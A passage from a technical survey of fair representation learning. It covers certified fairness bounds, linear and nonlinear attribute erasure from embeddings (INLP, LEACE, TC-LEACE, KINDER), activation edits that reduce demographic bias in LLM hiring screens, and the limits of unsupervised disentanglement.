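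They didn't test this suggestion, and it fits poorly with the adversarial classifier's strong result on COMPAS. A final layer may also ignore the part of Z that contains S, as in the X-ray example with two coordinates.

### Guarantees for every later classifier

Gupta and colleagues proved that a limit on I(Z;S) also limits the gap in positive predictions, Δ, for any classifier that uses only Z. For two groups of equal size, their formula implies

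I(Z;S) ≥ Δ²/8,

with natural logarithms. A representation with 0.03 bits about S, or 0.02 in these units, therefore has a gap of at most 40 percentage points. The 60% feature in the first section contains that much information, and its own gap is 20 points, so the limit is loose. To guarantee a gap of at most 10 points, I(Z;S) would have to be below 0.002 bits.

This guarantee is only as good as the estimate of I(Z;S), and an imperfect adversary's estimate is too low. Gupta and colleagues instead derive an upper limit from

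I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|S),

which holds if the encoder uses only X and independent noise. They overestimate the first quantity with the same kind of normal-distribution penalty as the variational autoencoder. They underestimate the second by testing how well a network can match people to their own representations among those of others in the same group. In their main experiments, however, they gave the second quantity double weight because this worked better, so the penalty was no longer an upper limit on I(Z;S).

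Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, get a guarantee that anyone can compute by restricting Z to a small number of cells. A decision tree sorts people with questions such as whether they are older than 24. Training chooses questions that minimise

(1 − γ)·G(Y) + γ·(0.5 − G(S)),

where G = 2p(1 − p) and p is the share of a cell with one of the two values. G is 0.5 for an even mixture and 0 if everyone is the same. The tree therefore favours cells in which most people have the same outcome and the two groups are equally common.

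Z has so few possible values that the best adversary can be found without training. In each cell, it guesses the group that is overrepresented there. In the four-cell example, it is right for 70% of each sex, so its score on Madras and colleagues' scale is 0.7 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, and no classifier can have a gap above 40 points.

The remaining uncertainty comes from sampling. If 50 of the 100 sampled people in a cell are women, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of women runs from about 40% to 60%. With 5,000 out of 10,000, it runs from 49% to 51%. FARE takes the worst end of the interval for each cell, allows for error in group and cell sizes, and produces a certificate, which is an upper limit on the gap that holds with 95% confidence.

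On hospital records with age as S, a classifier trained on one FARE representation had 79.3% accuracy and a measured gap of 26.2 points, below the certified upper bound of 39.1 points. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 more classifiers on that representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and none had a gap above the bound.

The certificate covers any classifier, but only for people from the same population as the sample and only if Z is the classifier's sole input. It no longer holds if a lender adds postcodes to Z. Certificates can also be too loose to be useful. On one later task, a representation had a measured gap of at most 20 points, but its certificate guaranteed only that the gap would not exceed 73 points.

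A newer method, FRG, lets users choose the largest acceptable gap and how often the method may exceed it. In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) train an encoder much like the variational fair autoencoder, then train a separate adversary. They measure the gap in the adversary's guesses on people set aside for this test and calculate an upper confidence limit for it. If the limit is low enough, FRG returns the encoder. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found" and doesn't try another encoder on the same people, because after enough attempts one would pass by luck.

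Luo and colleagues allowed a failure rate of 10% and trained each method on 20 random training sets per setting. FRG stayed within the chosen gap at least 90% of the time on all three datasets and returned an encoder at least 90% of the time. Most of the six older methods, including those of Madras and Gupta, failed more often on new data. FARE also kept its gaps small, but its certificates were often several times larger than the chosen gap.

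Twenty runs are a weak test of a 10% failure rate, since a method that failed 20% of the time would still fail at most twice in about one in five sets of twenty runs. FRG's guarantee also assumes the best possible adversary, which Luo and colleagues can only approximate by training a network. FARE can calculate its best adversary from counts, so its guarantee needs weaker assumptions.

### Representations trained for one task

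A data owner who shares representations usually doesn't know what recipients will predict from them. In *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning*, Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) object that most studies judge a representation mainly on the task used to train it. A method could score just as well on that task by replacing Z with a single bit, its own prediction of Y, but that bit would be almost useless for a different task.

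In their benchmark, TransFair, Pouget and colleagues trained encoders on one task and tested the representations on four others, which ranged from closely related to unrelated. They used census records of 183,896 Californians, with sex as S, and 218,415 patient records from the Heritage Health dataset, with age (above or below 60) as S. They tested five methods, including FARE, Gupta's method and fair normalizing flows, which a later section covers.

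All five did reasonably well on closely related tasks and worse on the others. In the patient records, the encoders learned from the Charlson index, a measure of serious illness. On weakly related conditions, some of the supposedly fair representations led to larger gaps between age groups than the original data did. Such a gap also proves that they still leaked information about age.

One likely reason is that the Charlson index is related to age. An encoder trained to predict it may discard the information most useful for predicting other conditions, so a later classifier has to rely on the age-related information that remains. FARE balanced accuracy and fairness reasonably well when Pouget and colleagues trained it directly on the other tasks, so those tasks were not too hard in themselves.

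They also tried rewarding encoders for reconstructing the original data instead of predicting one outcome. This clearly improved FARE on weakly related tasks, made it worse on closely related ones, and helped two other methods only slightly. To preserve more detail, they allowed FARE up to 12,800 cells, but its certificate generally can't be computed with more than 200 cells.

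## Erasing an attribute from finished embeddings

Many organisations use representations from a model that they did not train and cannot retrain. A hospital might run its X-rays through a public foundation model once, store the resulting embeddings (lists of numbers), and share them instead of the images. Linear erasure edits these embeddings with a fixed formula. The owner needs to know S for a sample of people to fit the formula, but can then apply it to anyone's embeddings.

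### Deleting one direction at a time

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Shauli Ravfogel, Yanai Elazar and others introduced in 2020, repeats two steps. It trains a linear classifier to predict S, then deletes the direction that this classifier used. If w is the classifier's list of weights, the deletion replaces each embedding z with

z − w(w·z)/(w·w).

INLP stops when a newly trained linear classifier does no better than guessing.

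Kumar and colleagues' example of profession and gender, from the section on tweets, illustrates the drawback. Suppose there are equal numbers of women and men, and 80% of the women but 20% of the men work in profession A. Everyone else works in profession B. Each embedding has one coordinate for profession and one for gender.

| | Share of their sex | Original embedding | After one round of INLP | After LEACE |
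| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women in profession A | 80% | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.4, −0.4) |
| Women in profession B | 20% | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) | (−1.6, 1.6) |
| Men in profession A | 20% | (1, −3) | (2, −2) | (1.6, −1.6) |
| Men in profession B | 80% | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (−0.4, 0.4) |

The first round deletes the direction that a wide-margin classifier uses, the sum of the two coordinates. The positions of the people at (−2, 2) and (2, −2) still reveal their sex, so a second round has to delete the only direction left. This puts everyone at (0, 0), which also destroys the information about profession. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, so a few rounds do less damage, but each one can remove something useful.

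### LEACE

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) replaced the repeated training with a single formula. The method, least-squares concept erasure, gives every group the same average embedding. It does this with the smallest mean squared change possible for an edit that multiplies embeddings by a matrix and adds a constant.

Belrose and colleagues call embeddings linearly guarded if no linear score b + w·z predicts S with a lower average loss than the best constant guess, whatever convex loss is used, including cross-entropy. This holds if and only if the average embedding is the same for every value of S.

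Suppose the average embedding E[Z|S=s] is the same for every group s. Then a linear score b + w·Z also has the same average in every group. If the loss is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that each group's average loss is at least the loss at that average score. Giving everyone the average score would therefore do at least as well, so no linear score can beat the best constant.

Now suppose there are two groups and their averages differ. The best constant guess gives everyone the probability p = P(S=1). Starting from that guess, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the weights is

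E[(p − S)Z] = −Cov(Z,S) = −p(1 − p)(E[Z|S=1] − E[Z|S=0]).

This is not zero, so a small change in the weights lowers the loss, and a linear classifier predicts better than the constant. Linear guardedness therefore holds if and only if the averages are equal, which is equivalent to every coordinate having zero covariance with S.

The LEACE formula is

r(z) = z − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (z − μ),

where μ is the average embedding and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. The calculation has three steps:

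1. Subtract μ and multiply by Σ^(−1/2). This is called whitening, and it gives the data the same variance in every direction.
2. Apply P, which keeps only the part that lies along the differences between the whitened group averages.
3. Multiply by Σ^(1/2) to undo the whitening, and subtract the result from z.

With two groups there is only one direction to remove. If δ is the difference between the group averages, the formula becomes

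r(z) = z − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

In the example, the difference between the two group averages, δ, is (1.2, 2.8). LEACE subtracts (0.3, 0.7) times the sum of an embedding's coordinates, while INLP subtracts (0.5, 0.5) times that sum. LEACE moves each embedding parallel to the line between the group averages, so a single step makes the averages equal. Profession can still be read from the first coordinate, which remains positive in profession A and negative in profession B.

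A language model produces a new representation at each layer, so Belrose and colleagues also apply LEACE to every layer in turn, a procedure they call concept scrubbing.

### What equal averages miss

Linear guardedness concerns loss, so some linear rules can still guess S better than chance. After LEACE, someone who guesses "woman" whenever the first coordinate is positive is still right for 80% of people in the example. Logistic regression would not find this rule, because the few extreme embeddings balance the many moderate ones and it minimizes its loss by giving everyone a probability of 50%. As with the 2013 prototypes, equal averages do not guarantee equal decisions. A lender who approved everyone with a positive first coordinate would accept 80% of women and 20% of men.

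Nonlinear probes can recover even more. Let u and S be independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let Z = (u, u XOR S), where XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. When S = 0, the embedding is (0, 0) or (1, 1) with equal probability. When S = 1, it is (0, 1) or (1, 0). Both groups have the same mean, (0.5, 0.5), so LEACE leaves the embeddings unchanged. But a nonlinear probe can recover S exactly from the coordinates z₁ and z₂ of Z, because S = (z₁ − z₂)².

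Real embeddings behave similarly, as the earlier experiment on X-ray foundation models showed: a small neural network could still predict sex after linear removal.

### Leakage among people with the same outcome

A hospital that shares embeddings for diagnosing a disease may also share the diagnoses. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore ask what an embedding reveals about S among people with the same task label Y, the outcome that recipients are allowed to predict. They call this conditional leakage. In the example, the first coordinate after LEACE is 0.4 for women in profession A and 1.6 for men in profession A, so anyone who knows a person's profession can work out their sex from the embedding.

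A better formula could not have avoided this without losing the linear information about profession. Let π₁ and π₀ be the shares of people with Y = 1 in the groups S = 1 and S = 0, and let β = π₁ − π₀. Suppose there is no linear conditional leakage, so that the average embedding depends only on Y. Call it m₁ for people with Y = 1 and m₀ for people with Y = 0. The average embedding in group s is then

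E[Z|S=s] = π_s m₁ + (1 − π_s) m₀ = m₀ + π_s(m₁ − m₀),

and the gap between the two groups is

E[Z|S=1] − E[Z|S=0] = β(m₁ − m₀).

LEACE makes this gap zero. The two kinds of erasure can therefore both hold only if β = 0, meaning Y is equally common in both groups, or m₁ = m₀. In the second case, linear classifiers trained on the embeddings cannot learn the task.

In the example, β = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so profession alone predicts sex with an AUROC of 0.5 + β/2 = 0.8. If we pick a woman and a man at random, there is a 64% chance that she is in profession A and he is in B, which counts as a success, and a 32% chance that they have the same profession, which counts as half a success. The total is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8. He and colleagues call this score the imputation ceiling. If an embedding reveals nothing about S beyond what Y does, no probe can exceed the ceiling. A higher score therefore proves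 conditional leakage, but a lower one does not rule it out.

Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), equalizes the group averages separately for people with Y = 1 and people with Y = 0. It uses the LEACE formula, except that P now covers up to two directions, one for each value of Y. In the example, it moves everyone in profession A to (1, 0.2) and everyone in profession B to (−1, −0.2). This keeps profession intact, and the embedding predicts sex no better than profession alone does. The owner needs S and Y to fit the formula but not to apply it. TC-LEACE enforces the linear part of class-conditional invariance. A later section covers how this invariance affects fairness.

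The conflict also explains why LEACE can damage the main task. On the first coordinate, it narrowed the gap between the two large groups, women in A and men in B, from 2 units to 0.8 (a factor of 1 − β), and widened the gap between the two small groups from 2 units to 3.2 (a factor of 1 + β). When scores overlap, as they do in real data, the narrower gap makes people who fit the usual pattern harder to classify.

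He and colleagues derive the size of this loss for normally distributed scores. Suppose a profession classifier has an AUROC of 0.90 before erasure for every pairing of sexes. At β = 0.6, LEACE would lower the AUROC to about 0.70 when comparing women in A with men in B, and raise it to 0.98 when comparing men in A with women in B. These make up 64% and 4% of all comparisons, respectively, so the overall AUROC would fall to about 0.77.

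### Chest tubes in X-rays

He and colleagues tested both methods on 19,237 chest X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. Y was pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall. S was the presence of a chest tube, which drains the air and shows that the patient has been treated. Pneumothorax appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without, so β was 0.77 and the imputation ceiling was 0.886.

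The embeddings came from RAD-DINO, a foundation model for chest X-rays. The researchers fitted the erasure formulas on one set of patients, trained new probes for S on different patients, and tested the probes on patients from neither set. They tried logistic regression and a neural network as the probe and chose between them using validation data.

| AUROC | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
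| Chest tube, from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, with logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE passed two common checks, but a probe given both the embeddings and the diagnosis still scored 0.771 at distinguishing patients with a tube from those without. In the first check, a linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit the formula scored exactly 0.5. LEACE guarantees that result, so it is no evidence about new patients. In the second, the best probe without the diagnosis scored 0.804, below the ceiling of 0.886, which on its own suggests that the embeddings reveal no more than the diagnosis does.

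TC-LEACE left about as much conditional leakage as LEACE but avoided 76% of the loss in linear diagnosis. TC-LEACE preserves the link between tubes and pneumothorax by design, so a hospital that tested only the embedding would wrongly conclude that TC-LEACE leaks more.

After LEACE, the linear classifier detected pneumothorax less well in patients with a tube than in patients without one, as the theory predicts. The neural network's AUROC fell by only 0.021. LEACE had therefore made much of the evidence of pneumothorax unusable by linear classifiers without removing it from the embeddings.

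Part of the linear leakage came from applying the formulas to new patients. Only 170 images showed a tube without pneumothorax, so the averages for that group are imprecise. In a follow-up test, He and colleagues fitted the formulas on the same embeddings they released. After LEACE, logistic regression still scored 0.56 among patients without pneumothorax and 0.53 among those with it. After TC-LEACE, it scored 0.50 and 0.48. The conflict in the proof is therefore real, but it accounts for only a small part of what a neural network could find. In this test, the network scored 0.74 after LEACE and 0.66 after TC-LEACE.

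SPLINCE is a variant of LEACE that preserves the covariance between the embedding and Y. When linear classifiers were retrained on the erased embeddings, its results differed from LEACE's by at most 0.009.

A method much like the one in the earlier study of X-ray foundation models subtracts from each embedding the part that a linear formula predicts from S. This made conditional leakage worse, raising the neural network's AUROC among patients with the same diagnosis from 0.877 to 0.944. Most images with a tube also show pneumothorax, which is partly why they differ from other images. The subtraction removes this average difference from every image with a tube, even one without pneumothorax, and so adds a new difference between patients with the same diagnosis.

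### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

One pair of attributes cannot show how these effects depend on β, so He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that are each labelled for 40 attributes. In each pair, one attribute was the task and the other stood in for S. The size of β ranged from 0 to 0.684, the value for smiling as Y and high cheekbones as S. Most of these attributes are not sensitive, but the pairs cover many levels of association. The embeddings came from four general-purpose image models.

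After LEACE, linear probes on new photographs had average AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.55 for S, depending on the image model. Neural network probes reached 0.86 to 0.90, and scored about the same among people with the same Y. LEACE left 92% to 97% of the original conditional leakage, measured as the probe's AUROC minus 0.5. TC-LEACE lowered the AUROC among people with the same Y by less than 0.01 more than LEACE did.

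The two methods differed mainly in their effect on the task. In the most strongly associated third of pairs, TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of the loss that LEACE caused when a linear classifier compared people from different groups, but it had almost no benefit for weakly associated pairs. Across all 85 pairs, its advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. An owner can estimate beforehand whether the choice matters, because a formula based on the original embeddings predicted LEACE's loss in these comparisons to within about 0.003 on average.

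### Nonlinear erasure

Nonlinear erasure tries to make the embedding independent of S, so that even neural networks cannot predict S from it. An embedding that is independent of S can still leak S conditionally. For example, if Y and S are independent coin flips and the embedding is Y XOR S, the embedding alone reveals nothing about S, but anyone who also knows Y can calculate S exactly.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an autoencoder on finished embeddings from language models. The finished embedding is the input X, and the new encoder turns it into a code Z of 512 numbers. As in the variational fair autoencoder, the decoder reconstructs X from both Z and S. Training minimises

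reconstruction error + λ·HSIC(Z,S).

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) works much like MMD and, with suitable functions, is zero only if Z and S are independent. It doesn't require balancing an adversary against the encoder.

The reconstruction term has a justification in information theory. If Z is independent of S, then

I(X;Z) = H(X|S) − H(X|Z,S).

The encoder cannot change H(X|S), and perfect reconstruction reduces H(X|Z,S) to zero, so Z then contains as much information about X as any code independent of S can. The full guarantee also assumes that everything else in X is independent of S, which rarely holds for real attributes. In a simulation, Simai and colleagues gradually linked S to one of three other factors. As the link strengthened, a probe for S stayed at chance, but the code lost information about the linked factor while keeping information about the other two.

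They tested the method on Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. They compared it with INLP and five newer methods, of which Obliviator was the strongest. The main probe was a neural network with five hidden layers, which they trained three times on each set of codes, using the highest accuracy. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.7% of the time.

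| Source of the embeddings | Probe's accuracy, gender | Profession accuracy, new method | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | about 56% | about 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | about 57% | about 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | about 63% | about 81% | 66–74% |

Obliviator's higher figures generally come from a version that uses the profession labels during erasure; the new method does not need these labels. The comparison reports the best of five training runs for each method, so a typical run may do worse.

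Profession accuracy was about 80% with the original BERT embeddings, so erasure lowered it by roughly six percentage points. Some loss is unavoidable because gender and profession are linked in these biographies. The probes received only the codes, so their scores do not measure leakage among people in the same profession.

Simai and colleagues also trained three other kinds of probe on codes made from BERT embeddings: a smaller neural network, a support vector machine (SVM) and k-nearest neighbours. An SVM can draw curved boundaries between groups, while k-nearest neighbours predicts a person's group from the most similar people in its training data. The two tweet tasks use the corpus from the section on tweets, again with dialect as a proxy for race.

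| Probe's accuracy for S / accuracy on the task | Biographies | Tweets, mentions | Tweets, sentiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network, four layers | 55.6% / 73.3% | 52.9% / 69.1% | 64.1% / 67.2% |
| SVM | 54.3% / 75.4% | 56.0% / 70.7% | 63.8% / 65.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% / 74.8% | 57.3% / 70.3% | 62.4% / 62.1% |
| Always guessing the larger group | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |

On the mention task, nearest neighbours detected more than twice as much leakage as the neural network, so a developer who tried only the network would have underestimated it.

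Simai and colleagues also confirmed without a probe that some dependence remained. They measured HSIC on held-out tweets and checked whether it was larger than when they shuffled S at random. With 1,000 tweets, none of 20 samples showed significant dependence. With 5,000, 13 of 20 did for mentions and 10 of 20 for sentiment, compared with about one expected by chance. A recipient with little labelled data might therefore miss dependence that one with more data would find.

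*KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) also deletes directions, but first turns each embedding into a longer list of nonlinear features. Each feature is the cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the coordinates. In the XOR example, cos(π(z₁ − z₂)) is 1 when S = 0 and −1 when S = 1, so the groups' averages on that feature would differ and a linear deletion could remove the difference. KINDER finds the directions in which the groups' average features differ and deletes them. Higher-order versions also compare how the features vary together within each group.

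KINDER guarantees equality only for the group statistics it compares, and only if it can estimate them exactly. On tweets, removing only the differences in averages reduced HSIC by 2.5%. Also removing differences in second- and third-order statistics reduced it by 57%, so considerable dependence remained. On the same tweets, normalised HSIC was 0.46 with KINDER and 0.56 with INLP. These figures do not directly show how accurately a probe could predict the attribute.

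Mogharabin and colleagues compared KINDER with INLP, LEACE and several other projection methods. They tuned every method for accuracy on the main task. The table shows averages over three runs on the biographies. The gender gap measures how differently the classifier recognises the same profession in men's and women's biographies, combined over all 28 professions.

| BERT embeddings of biographies | Profession accuracy | Gender gap in true positive rates |
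| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 80.1% | 19.6 points |
| INLP | 79.0% | 14.7 points |
| LEACE | 79.4% | 13.0 points |
| KINDER | 82.1% | 14.3 points |

KINDER had the highest accuracy, but LEACE had the smallest gap. Erasure rarely improves accuracy. The improvement here may have come from the extra nonlinear features helping the profession classifier, rather than from the deletion.

### Language models that screen job applicants

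An employer who uses a language model to choose candidates for interview mainly needs fair decisions and may never share the model's representations. The representations can then still contain information about race or gender, as long as it does not affect who is chosen. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether linear edits can prevent that effect.

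Karvonen and Marks found that simple instructions to avoid bias, which earlier studies had suggested were enough, failed once they added realistic details such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between racial or gender groups. They found such differences in commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, and in open models such as Gemma-3 and Mistral-24B.

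They then used a simple synthetic dataset to find directions related to race and gender in the models' activations, the internal representations computed as a model processes text. They neutralised these directions with an affine edit while the model read each application. Like LEACE, this edit can add a constant as well as remove a direction, so it can move everyone's activations to the same neutral value along that direction instead of to zero. The differences in interview rates fell to less than 1% in most cases and stayed below 2.5% in all, with little loss of general performance. The edit requires access to the model's activations, so an employer who can only send text to a commercial model cannot apply it.

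These results concern decisions, and they do not show that a probe could no longer find race or gender in the activations.

Applications can also contain proxies, such as a degree from a historically Black college, which in the United States is strong evidence of an applicant's race even if the employer removes the applicant's name. Editing the activations could counteract this inference if the college's name shifts them in the same direction as an explicit mention of race. The edit might not help if the model has learned to rate graduates of that college differently without representing their race along that direction. An employer could check by submitting otherwise identical applications that name different colleges of similar academic standing, with and without the edit.

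## Disentanglement without labels: synthetic images with independent and correlated factors

The removal methods in earlier sections all required the value of S for at least some people. Often nobody has recorded it, and the developers of a general-purpose representation may not know which attributes will be sensitive in later uses. Disentanglement tries to avoid the need for S by giving each factor of variation in the data its own coordinates in Z. In photographs of faces, the factors might include age, expression and lighting. A classifier for expression could then ignore the coordinates for age, even if nobody had labelled the photographs by age.

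To check whether a representation separates the factors, researchers need to know the true value of every factor in every image, so they mostly use computer-generated images. The images in Shapes3D, for example, show a simple object in a room and vary in factors such as the object's size, its colour and the azimuth (the horizontal viewing angle). Researchers treat one factor as S and another as Y.

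### Variational autoencoders

Most of these methods extend the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in 2014. It works like the variational fair autoencoder in the section on tabular data, but without S and without the penalty on differences between groups. Training therefore maximises

E[log p(X|Z)] − KL(q(Z|X) ‖ N(0,1)),

where q(Z|X) is the normal distribution from which training draws Z, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ that the encoder computes for each coordinate. The second term acts as a charge for information, and for a single coordinate it equals

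½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

A coordinate that does not depend on the image can have μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, which adds no penalty. A coordinate with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, which records a value quite precisely, adds a penalty of 2.3. It is worth using only if it improves the first term, which rewards good reconstructions, by more than 2.3.

Higgins et al. (2017), in *Beta-VAE*, multiplied the second term by an adjustable number β. With β = 4, the precise coordinate costs 9.2. The idea is that if information is expensive, the cheapest way to describe an image will be to record each factor once, in its own coordinate. Averaged over all images, the term that β multiplies is the sum of two parts:

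I(X;Z) + KL(q(Z) ‖ N(0,1)),

where q(Z) is the distribution of Z over the whole dataset. The second part pushes the coordinates towards independence, because the coordinates of the standard normal distribution are independent. But the first part is the information that Z contains about the image, so a large β also makes reconstructions worse.

FactorVAE, the method of *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018), penalises only the dependence between coordinates. It keeps the ordinary VAE objective and subtracts

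γ · KL(q(Z) ‖ q(Z₁)q(Z₂)…q(Z_d)),

where d is the number of coordinates and γ sets the strength of the penalty. This divergence, called the total correlation, is zero if the coordinates are independent. For two normally distributed coordinates with a correlation of 0.8, it is −½ log₂(1 − 0.8²), or 0.74 bits.

Nobody can compute the total correlation exactly for a neural network, so FactorVAE estimates it by training a discriminator, a classifier much like an adversary. According to the *Review of Disentanglement Approaches for Medical Applications* (2022), the discriminator estimates the probability that a representation is real rather than one whose coordinates were drawn independently. Shuffling each coordinate separately across images produces the independent version. If the discriminator cannot distinguish real representations from shuffled ones, the estimated total correlation is zero.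 A weak discriminator, like any weak adversary, will underestimate the dependence.

*Disentangling by Factorising* notes that a low total correlation is necessary but not sufficient for disentanglement. A representation of pure noise would have zero total correlation without separating any factors. Both penalties make the coordinates independent of each other, but the coordinates can still depend on S.

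### Measuring disentanglement with DCI

In *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, Eastwood and Williams (2018) proposed scores for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI). To compute them, researchers train a separate model to predict each factor from Z and record how important each coordinate is to each prediction. In a random forest, for example, a coordinate's importance is the share of the decision trees' splits that use it.

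Let R_ij be the importance of coordinate i for factor j, scaled so that the importances for each factor add up to 1. Dividing by the coordinate's total gives P_ij, the share of its importance that belongs to factor j. With K factors, the coordinate's disentanglement score is

D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_K P_ij,

which is 1 minus the entropy of those shares. It is 1 if the coordinate matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score is a weighted average in which a coordinate's weight is its share of the total importance, so unused coordinates don't count. Here is an invented example with two factors and three coordinates:

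| | Importance for size | Importance for azimuth | Disentanglement | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinate 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Coordinate 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Coordinate 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 |

The overall disentanglement is 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.53 + 0.05, or about 0.77. Completeness is the same calculation applied to the columns, and it measures how fully a single coordinate captures each factor. Here it is 0.70 for both factors. Informativeness measures how accurately the models predict the factors. In the studies below, "DCI score" means disentanglement alone.

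The disentanglement score measures how well factors are separated. Even a representation with perfect scores on all three measures would reveal S completely, because a probe could read the coordinate that records it. To remove S, the owner would have to find that coordinate and delete it, which is possible without labels if a person can see what changes in the decoder's output when the coordinate changes. In the example, deleting coordinate 2 to hide the azimuth would leave traces of it in coordinate 3 and destroy some information about size. Completeness therefore matters as much as disentanglement for removing a factor.

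Conversely, a representation with a low score can still contain all the information about the factors. Suppose the two coordinates are size + azimuth and size − azimuth, with both factors on the same scale. Half the sum of the coordinates is the size and half their difference is the azimuth, so a linear model predicts both factors perfectly. But both coordinates are equally important for both factors, so the disentanglement score is 0. In *DCI-ES*, Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) use this kind of mixture to argue for a separate measure of how easily a model can extract the information.

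The score also depends on the models used to measure the importances. On computer-generated images of a teapot, produced from five factors, Eastwood and Williams gave an ordinary VAE a score of 0.67 with linear models and 0.86 with random forests. β-VAE scored 0.66 and 0.90, so the choice of model changed the score far more than β-VAE's penalty did.

### Why images alone are not enough

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee disentanglement from unlabelled data alone. Suppose an image depends on two factors, a and b, which are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. Define

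u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2.

The joint density of a and b depends only on a² + b², which equals u² + v². So u and v are also independent standard normal variables.

Two hypothetical programs generate images. The first draws a and b at random and renders the picture. The second draws u and v at random, calculates a = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2, and renders the picture from a and b in the same way. Both produce the same images equally often, so no one can tell from a collection of images which program made it. But increasing a by 1 while b stays fixed changes both u and v by 0.71. A representation with separate coordinates for a and b is therefore disentangled for the first program and entangled for the second. If a were the sensitive attribute, a method that learned u and v as its coordinates would split the variation in a equally between them.

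The proof extends this to any number of independent factors with continuous distributions, provided there are at least two:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which gives it a uniform distribution.
2. Convert the percentiles into normally distributed values.
3. Rotate these values so that every new value depends on every old one.
4. Reverse steps 2 and 1 to return to the original distributions.

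The result has the same distribution as the original factors but mixes all of them, and there are infinitely many rotations to choose from.

Locatello and colleagues point out that disentanglement may still be possible in practice because both real data and models have structure. The assumptions built into a model, called inductive biases, include the design of the network and the way a VAE adds noise to each coordinate separately. They can favour a and b over u and v, but only if they happen to suit the data.

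To test existing assumptions, the researchers trained 12,600 models, covering every combination of six VAE-based methods (including β-VAE and FactorVAE), six penalty strengths, 50 random starting points and seven datasets. The four existing datasets were Shapes3D, Cars3D, SmallNORB (toys) and dSprites (flat white shapes). The other three were versions of dSprites with coloured shapes, noisy backgrounds or patches of Edvard Munch's *The Scream* behind the shapes.

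The method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random starting point. Because of this randomness, a run with a poor setting often scored higher than one with a good setting. The researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels, and reconstruction error and total correlation were of little use. Settings that worked well on one dataset did at least as well as randomly chosen settings on another only 59% of the time.

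They also found that, as the penalties grew stronger, the total correlation of the noisy draws of Z generally fell, while that of the means generally rose. The penalties apply to the draws during training, but users normally keep the means as their representation and discard the noise. Only one method, which directly penalises correlations between the means, consistently avoided the rise in the means' total correlation. A developer who checked only the quantity that training minimised would therefore have been misled, as can happen when an adversary's accuracy falls to chance.

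### Unfair predictions from independent factors

Some of the same researchers then tested whether disentanglement makes predictions fairer when nobody has recorded S. In *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019) assumed that Y and S are independent, so a classifier that always predicted Y correctly would satisfy demographic parity. They proved that the best possible classifier can still violate demographic parity if the data mix the two factors.

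For example, suppose y and s are independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and the classifier's only input is their sum, x = y + s.

| x | Possible values of (y, s) | Probability that y = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0% |
| 1 | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 50% |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 100% |

Suppose the classifier draws its predictions at random from these true probabilities. When s = 0, x is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the prediction is positive 25% of the time. When s = 1, x is equally likely to be 1 or 2, so the prediction is positive 75% of the time. Breaking the tie at x = 1 with a fixed rule would leave the gap at 50 points. For example, a classifier that always predicted 0 there would make positive predictions for none of the people with s = 0 and half of those with s = 1. The proof uses the smaller of y and s instead of their sum, which gives 33% and 67% with fair coins.

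In these examples the data have lost information, so when x = 1, which of the two factors is 1 can't be recovered from any representation. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that disentanglement may not help in such cases. It could help with images that show both factors clearly. If Y and S have separate coordinates, the best classifier can ignore those for S. But when the coordinates mix the two factors, the classifier has to undo the mixing, and if it does this imperfectly, its errors may depend on S.

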